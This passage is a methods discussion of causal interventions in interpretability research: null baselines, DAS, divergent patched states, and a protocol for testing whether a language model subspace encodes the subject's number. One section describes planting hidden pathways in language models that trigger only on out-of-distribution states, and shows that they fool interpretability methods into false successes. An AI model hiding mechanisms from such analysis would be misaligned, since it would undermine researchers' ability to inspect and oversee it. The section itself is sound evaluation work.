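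A small difference can also be statistically significant. If 100 random networks all score between 0.60 and 0.62 and the trained network scores 0.63, *p* is about 0.01, but the method would have produced almost the same score from an untrained network. Researchers should therefore report the difference between the scores as well as *p*.

A harder null model is a network that solves the same task with a different algorithm, as in the earlier comparison of an "or" network with an "and" network. Both had learned the task, so comparing them tests which algorithm a network uses much more directly than a comparison with random weights does.

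### Where a hypothesis holds

Researchers have to think of a rival hypothesis before they can test it. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for candidates by checking which interventions fail. They connect two inputs if swapping the proposed variable gives the predicted output in both directions. They then search for large groups of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.

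They first tried this on GPT-2 small, which they trained to compute "(*P* and *Q*) or *R*", where *P*, *Q* and *R* are each true half the time. At an early site, DAS reached an IIA of about 0.78 for the hypothesis that the site stores the final answer. The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether "*P* and *Q*" was true. Interventions worked well when both inputs came from the same group, but poorly when they came from different groups.

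A site that stores only *R* would explain this pattern. If the source's *R* is true, the patched network and the high-level model both output "true". If it is false, the network outputs the base's value of "*P* and *Q*", while the model outputs the source's value. These values match for 62.5% of random input pairs, so the expected IIA is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 0.81. Within either group, they always match, so the expected IIA is 100%.

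Li and colleagues then made "*P* and *Q*" a separate variable and repeated the procedure. They concluded that the network computes the formula as written rather than "(*P* or *R*) and (*Q* or *R*)". The two give the same answer on every input, so comparing answers could not have distinguished them.

Reporting a high IIA on inputs that were chosen because the interventions succeed on them would be circular. The researchers therefore train a classifier to assign new inputs to the groups. In one experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read descriptions of ten people filling containers and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis that the model finds the answer by its position in the list held mainly for the first three positions and the last one. IIA was 98% on new prompts that a classifier using SAE features assigned to the successful group.

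The procedure should also be compared with an intervention that has no effect, as the paper's experiment on cities shows. A subspace trained to isolate a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B had an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out data, but Li and colleagues found groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with an IIA of about 98%. Within a group of only English-speaking cities, swapping the language should change nothing, so an intervention with no effect would score 100%, and the high score is not evidence that the subspace represents English. A group supports the hypothesis only if the variable takes different values within it, as position did in the experiment with containers.

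The method improves the choice of hypothesis but still requires one, since it begins with a high-level variable and an alignment. The experiments mostly involve a single variable.

### A check on the size of an effect

Even the right hypothesis can come with an exaggerated effect. Shuffled labels and random networks give a baseline for a whole task or a whole network, but they don't show how much of an effect the trained network produces at a particular site. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a check in three steps:

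1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the site, either alone or as an addition to one other region of the same layer. Use the region that gives the larger effect on the training pairs.
2. Divide the learned effect by this whole-state effect. If the ratio is clearly above one, attribute the excess to the direction that training selected, and don't treat it as stronger evidence about the site.
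3. If copying the whole state has no clear effect but the learned direction does, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

In every case, they also hold the attention weights at their original values to see how much of the learned effect depends on changes in attention. The table shows the results of the check for the earlier film review, with effects given as multiples of the total effect *T*. The last row is for a different sentence, "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very".

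| Site in Qwen2.5-0.5B | Learned effect | Whole-state effect | Ratio | Removed by holding attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.102 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | At most 0.042 | – | 12% |

At "cherished", the whole-state effect is 0.102 *T* (95% interval 0.093 to 0.110). This is slightly larger than the 0.09 *T* from copying this state alone because the first step allows another region to contribute. The learned effect is 0.86 *T*, which is about 8.5 times the whole-state effect (interval 7.8 to 9.3) and exceeds it by about 0.76 *T*. The learned effect falls to 0.09 *T* when the attention weights stay fixed, so almost all of it depends on changing how strongly later positions attend to this word.

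The comparison reverses the ranking of two sites. The learned direction has almost three times as large an effect at "cherished" in layer 10 as at "sweet" in layer 2, but copying the whole state has about five times as large an effect at "sweet" as at "cherished". The third step applies at "very", where the direction has a sizeable effect but copying the whole state has no effect clearly above zero.

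One part of a state may carry only some of the information, so a ratio below one is not evidence against a direction. Even when the ratio is near one, the variable may be misnamed, as in the confusion between film topic and sentiment.

### States that no input produces

Patching combines parts of two states, and the result may be unlike any state the network reaches on its own. Suppose natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* found that interventions using mean differences, SAE reconstructions and Boundless DAS produced states that diverged from natural ones.

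Divergence is harmless for many claims if it does not affect what later layers compute. For example, if those layers use only the signs of coordinates, an unusual combination of magnitudes does not change the answer. The paper calls divergence "pernicious" when it activates a pathway that natural inputs do not activate, or changes behaviour in contexts the researcher did not test.

The paper's example of a hidden pathway has three units and answers "A" if their sum is positive. The researcher adds the difference between the mean A state and the mean B state to each B state:

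| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, second example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, both examples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B example after patching | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B example after patching | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to "A", so a score based on outputs would count both as successes. But unit 3 is never active for a natural input, so the first success is no evidence of how the network normally recognises A. The direction here is a difference of means, so hidden pathways can mislead researchers even when the direction isn't trained on the output. If the researcher only wanted to show that the direction can steer the network, the result would still be valid.

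To keep patched states closer to natural ones, the paper adds a loss that pulls each patched state towards an average of natural states with the intended variable values. In an artificial task, training DAS with only a version of this loss produced patched states with an earth mover's distance of 0.007 from natural states, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS. IIA stayed above 0.99, and the alignment transferred better to held-out classes. However, the high-level model determines which natural states to average, so the loss brings the hypothesis into training again. The paper also warns that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways.

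### Planted pathways

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful interventions rely on a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created known cases by planting such pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway switches on only when a later state goes beyond anything the test prompts produce, so the models behave normally on those prompts. If switching the pathways off after an intervention changes a successful answer back, that answer depended on them.

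DAS readily found these planted pathways. When the altered models chose between "he" and "she", 81–100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on the pathways, provided the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. For the choice between "is" and "are", the share ranged from almost none in GPT-2 small to about three quarters in Qwen2.5-7B with one kind of pathway. A high IIA in these models would be weak evidence about their original mechanism.

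A patched state's distance from natural states was a poor warning sign of false success. In the "he" or "she" task, the distance to the nearest natural state and a related measure identified false successes with an AUROC of 0.21–0.46, worse than guessing. False successes tended to lie closer to natural states than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can change the answer after a small, ordinary-looking shift in the state, while the network's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

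Their alternative test forces each neuron in the later MLPs at the last position into the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. When planted pathways pushed neurons outside their normal range, the test reached an AUROC of 0.82–1.00 on most combinations of model, task and pathway. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, its AUROC was only 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity helped in only some of these cases.

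### Rare abnormal activity and common excess effects

Liu and Chen also ran their test on the four models without planted pathways. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions, including whole-state patching, mean differences and DAS, depended on abnormal activity in later neurons. This seems hard to reconcile with Tanyel and Ayvaz's finding that DAS exceeded whole-state patching at most of the sites.

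The threshold is part of the explanation. Liu and Chen count a success as dependent on abnormal activity only if removing that activity reduces the effect by more than a typical natural margin, the usual gap in log odds between the two answers. Replacing an entire input typically moves the log odds from one margin in favour of one answer to one margin in favour of the other, so *T* is roughly two margins. A median excess of 0.14 *T* is therefore only about 0.28 margins, which would be well below the threshold even if it came entirely from abnormal neurons.

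Much of the excess also arises in ways that the test does not cover. Liu and Chen restrict the values of MLP neurons but not attention, which accounted for more than half of the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz found inside the network. Cross-entropy DAS usually exceeded *T* even at the last state before the output, where there are no later neurons to restrict.

An excess can also occur without abnormal values. A patch along one direction never moves the state further than copying the whole state would, and later neurons may stay within their usual ranges while their combination changes. On the planted pathways, the test flagged 80–94% of the false successes that involved neurons outside their range, but at most 2.6% of those that did not. The figure of 0.8% is therefore good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks rarely rely on extreme activity in single neurons, but it is little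 evidence of how much of a learned effect comes from the network.

The one exception in the unmodified models appeared when Liu and Chen barred DAS from both the direction it had originally found and the state's largest principal component. DAS still succeeded in a few cases, and in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of its 154 successes on "is" and "are" depended on abnormal activity. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 such successes did. Liu and Chen treat the Qwen cases as candidates for this dependence, because the restriction itself may affect later layers and make the dependence look larger than it is.

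### A protocol for a label-free method

Suppose a researcher suspects that a middle layer of a language model stores whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and wants to test this with a method that divides states into subspaces without using labels. The protocol below combines the tests above for this case, and it would also work for an SAE.

Before the test, the researcher writes down the claim that, at the last token before the verb, one subspace holds the subject's number and the model uses it to choose "is" or "are". The researcher also records the layer, the settings, the random seeds, the score and the smallest effect that would matter. The written plan includes at least two rival explanations, such as that the subspace holds the number of the nearest noun or whether the subject ends in "s". If the settings need tuning, the researcher tunes them on the method's own loss or on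 a variable other than the subject's number.

**What to hide from the method.** The researcher trains the method on ordinary text, without labels for grammatical number, pairs of singular and plural sentences, or the model's preference for "is" or "are". The researcher then splits a separate set of labelled sentences into halves that share no nouns, uses one half to select the subspace, and keeps the other for the final test. This selection is a form of supervision, which the researcher should report. Anyone who describes the subspace from example texts should not know the hypothesis.

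The test sentences should be ones for which the rival hypotheses predict different outputs. For example, the base can be "The author near the senators" and the source "The authors near the senator". If the subspace holds the subject's number, replacing its value in the base with its value from the source should make the model choose "are". If it holds the number of the nearest noun, the patched model should choose "is". Plurals without a final "s", such as "children", can similarly test whether the subspace holds number or only the presence of that letter.

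**Which nulls to run.** Different parts of the claim need different comparisons, and each null model must go through the same selection step as the real one:

- To test whether the method found a special subspace, divide the same layer at random 20 times, with subspaces of the same sizes.
- To test whether the layers learned to represent number, keep the trained embeddings, randomise the later weights 20 times, and compare how well the selected subspace predicts number.
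- To test whether the selection is too flexible, shuffle the number labels in the selection half.
- To test whether the network uses the site, compare the effect of the subspace with that of the whole state, and hold attention fixed.
- To test whether the method could have succeeded at all, plant a two-valued variable in a known subspace of a similar network and try to recover it.

**What would count against the hypothesis.** The researcher should decide this before opening the test half:

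| Result | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| The selected subspace does no better than those from random divisions | The claim that the method found number |
| Networks with random later weights predict number equally well | The claim that the layers learned to represent it |
| The patched model follows the nearest noun or the final "s" | The claim that the variable is the subject's number |
| Copying the whole state has no clear effect, alone or with another region | The claim that the model uses number at this site |
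| The subspace has a larger effect than the whole state | The use of the effect's size as evidence |
| Different seeds give subspaces with different effects | The claim that number has one identifiable subspace |
| The method also fails to find the planted variable | No claim about the model, because the method was too weak to test one |

If the hypothesis fails, the researcher can reasonably explore another layer or number of dimensions. But the results on the test nouns will have influenced that choice, so the next test needs new nouns.
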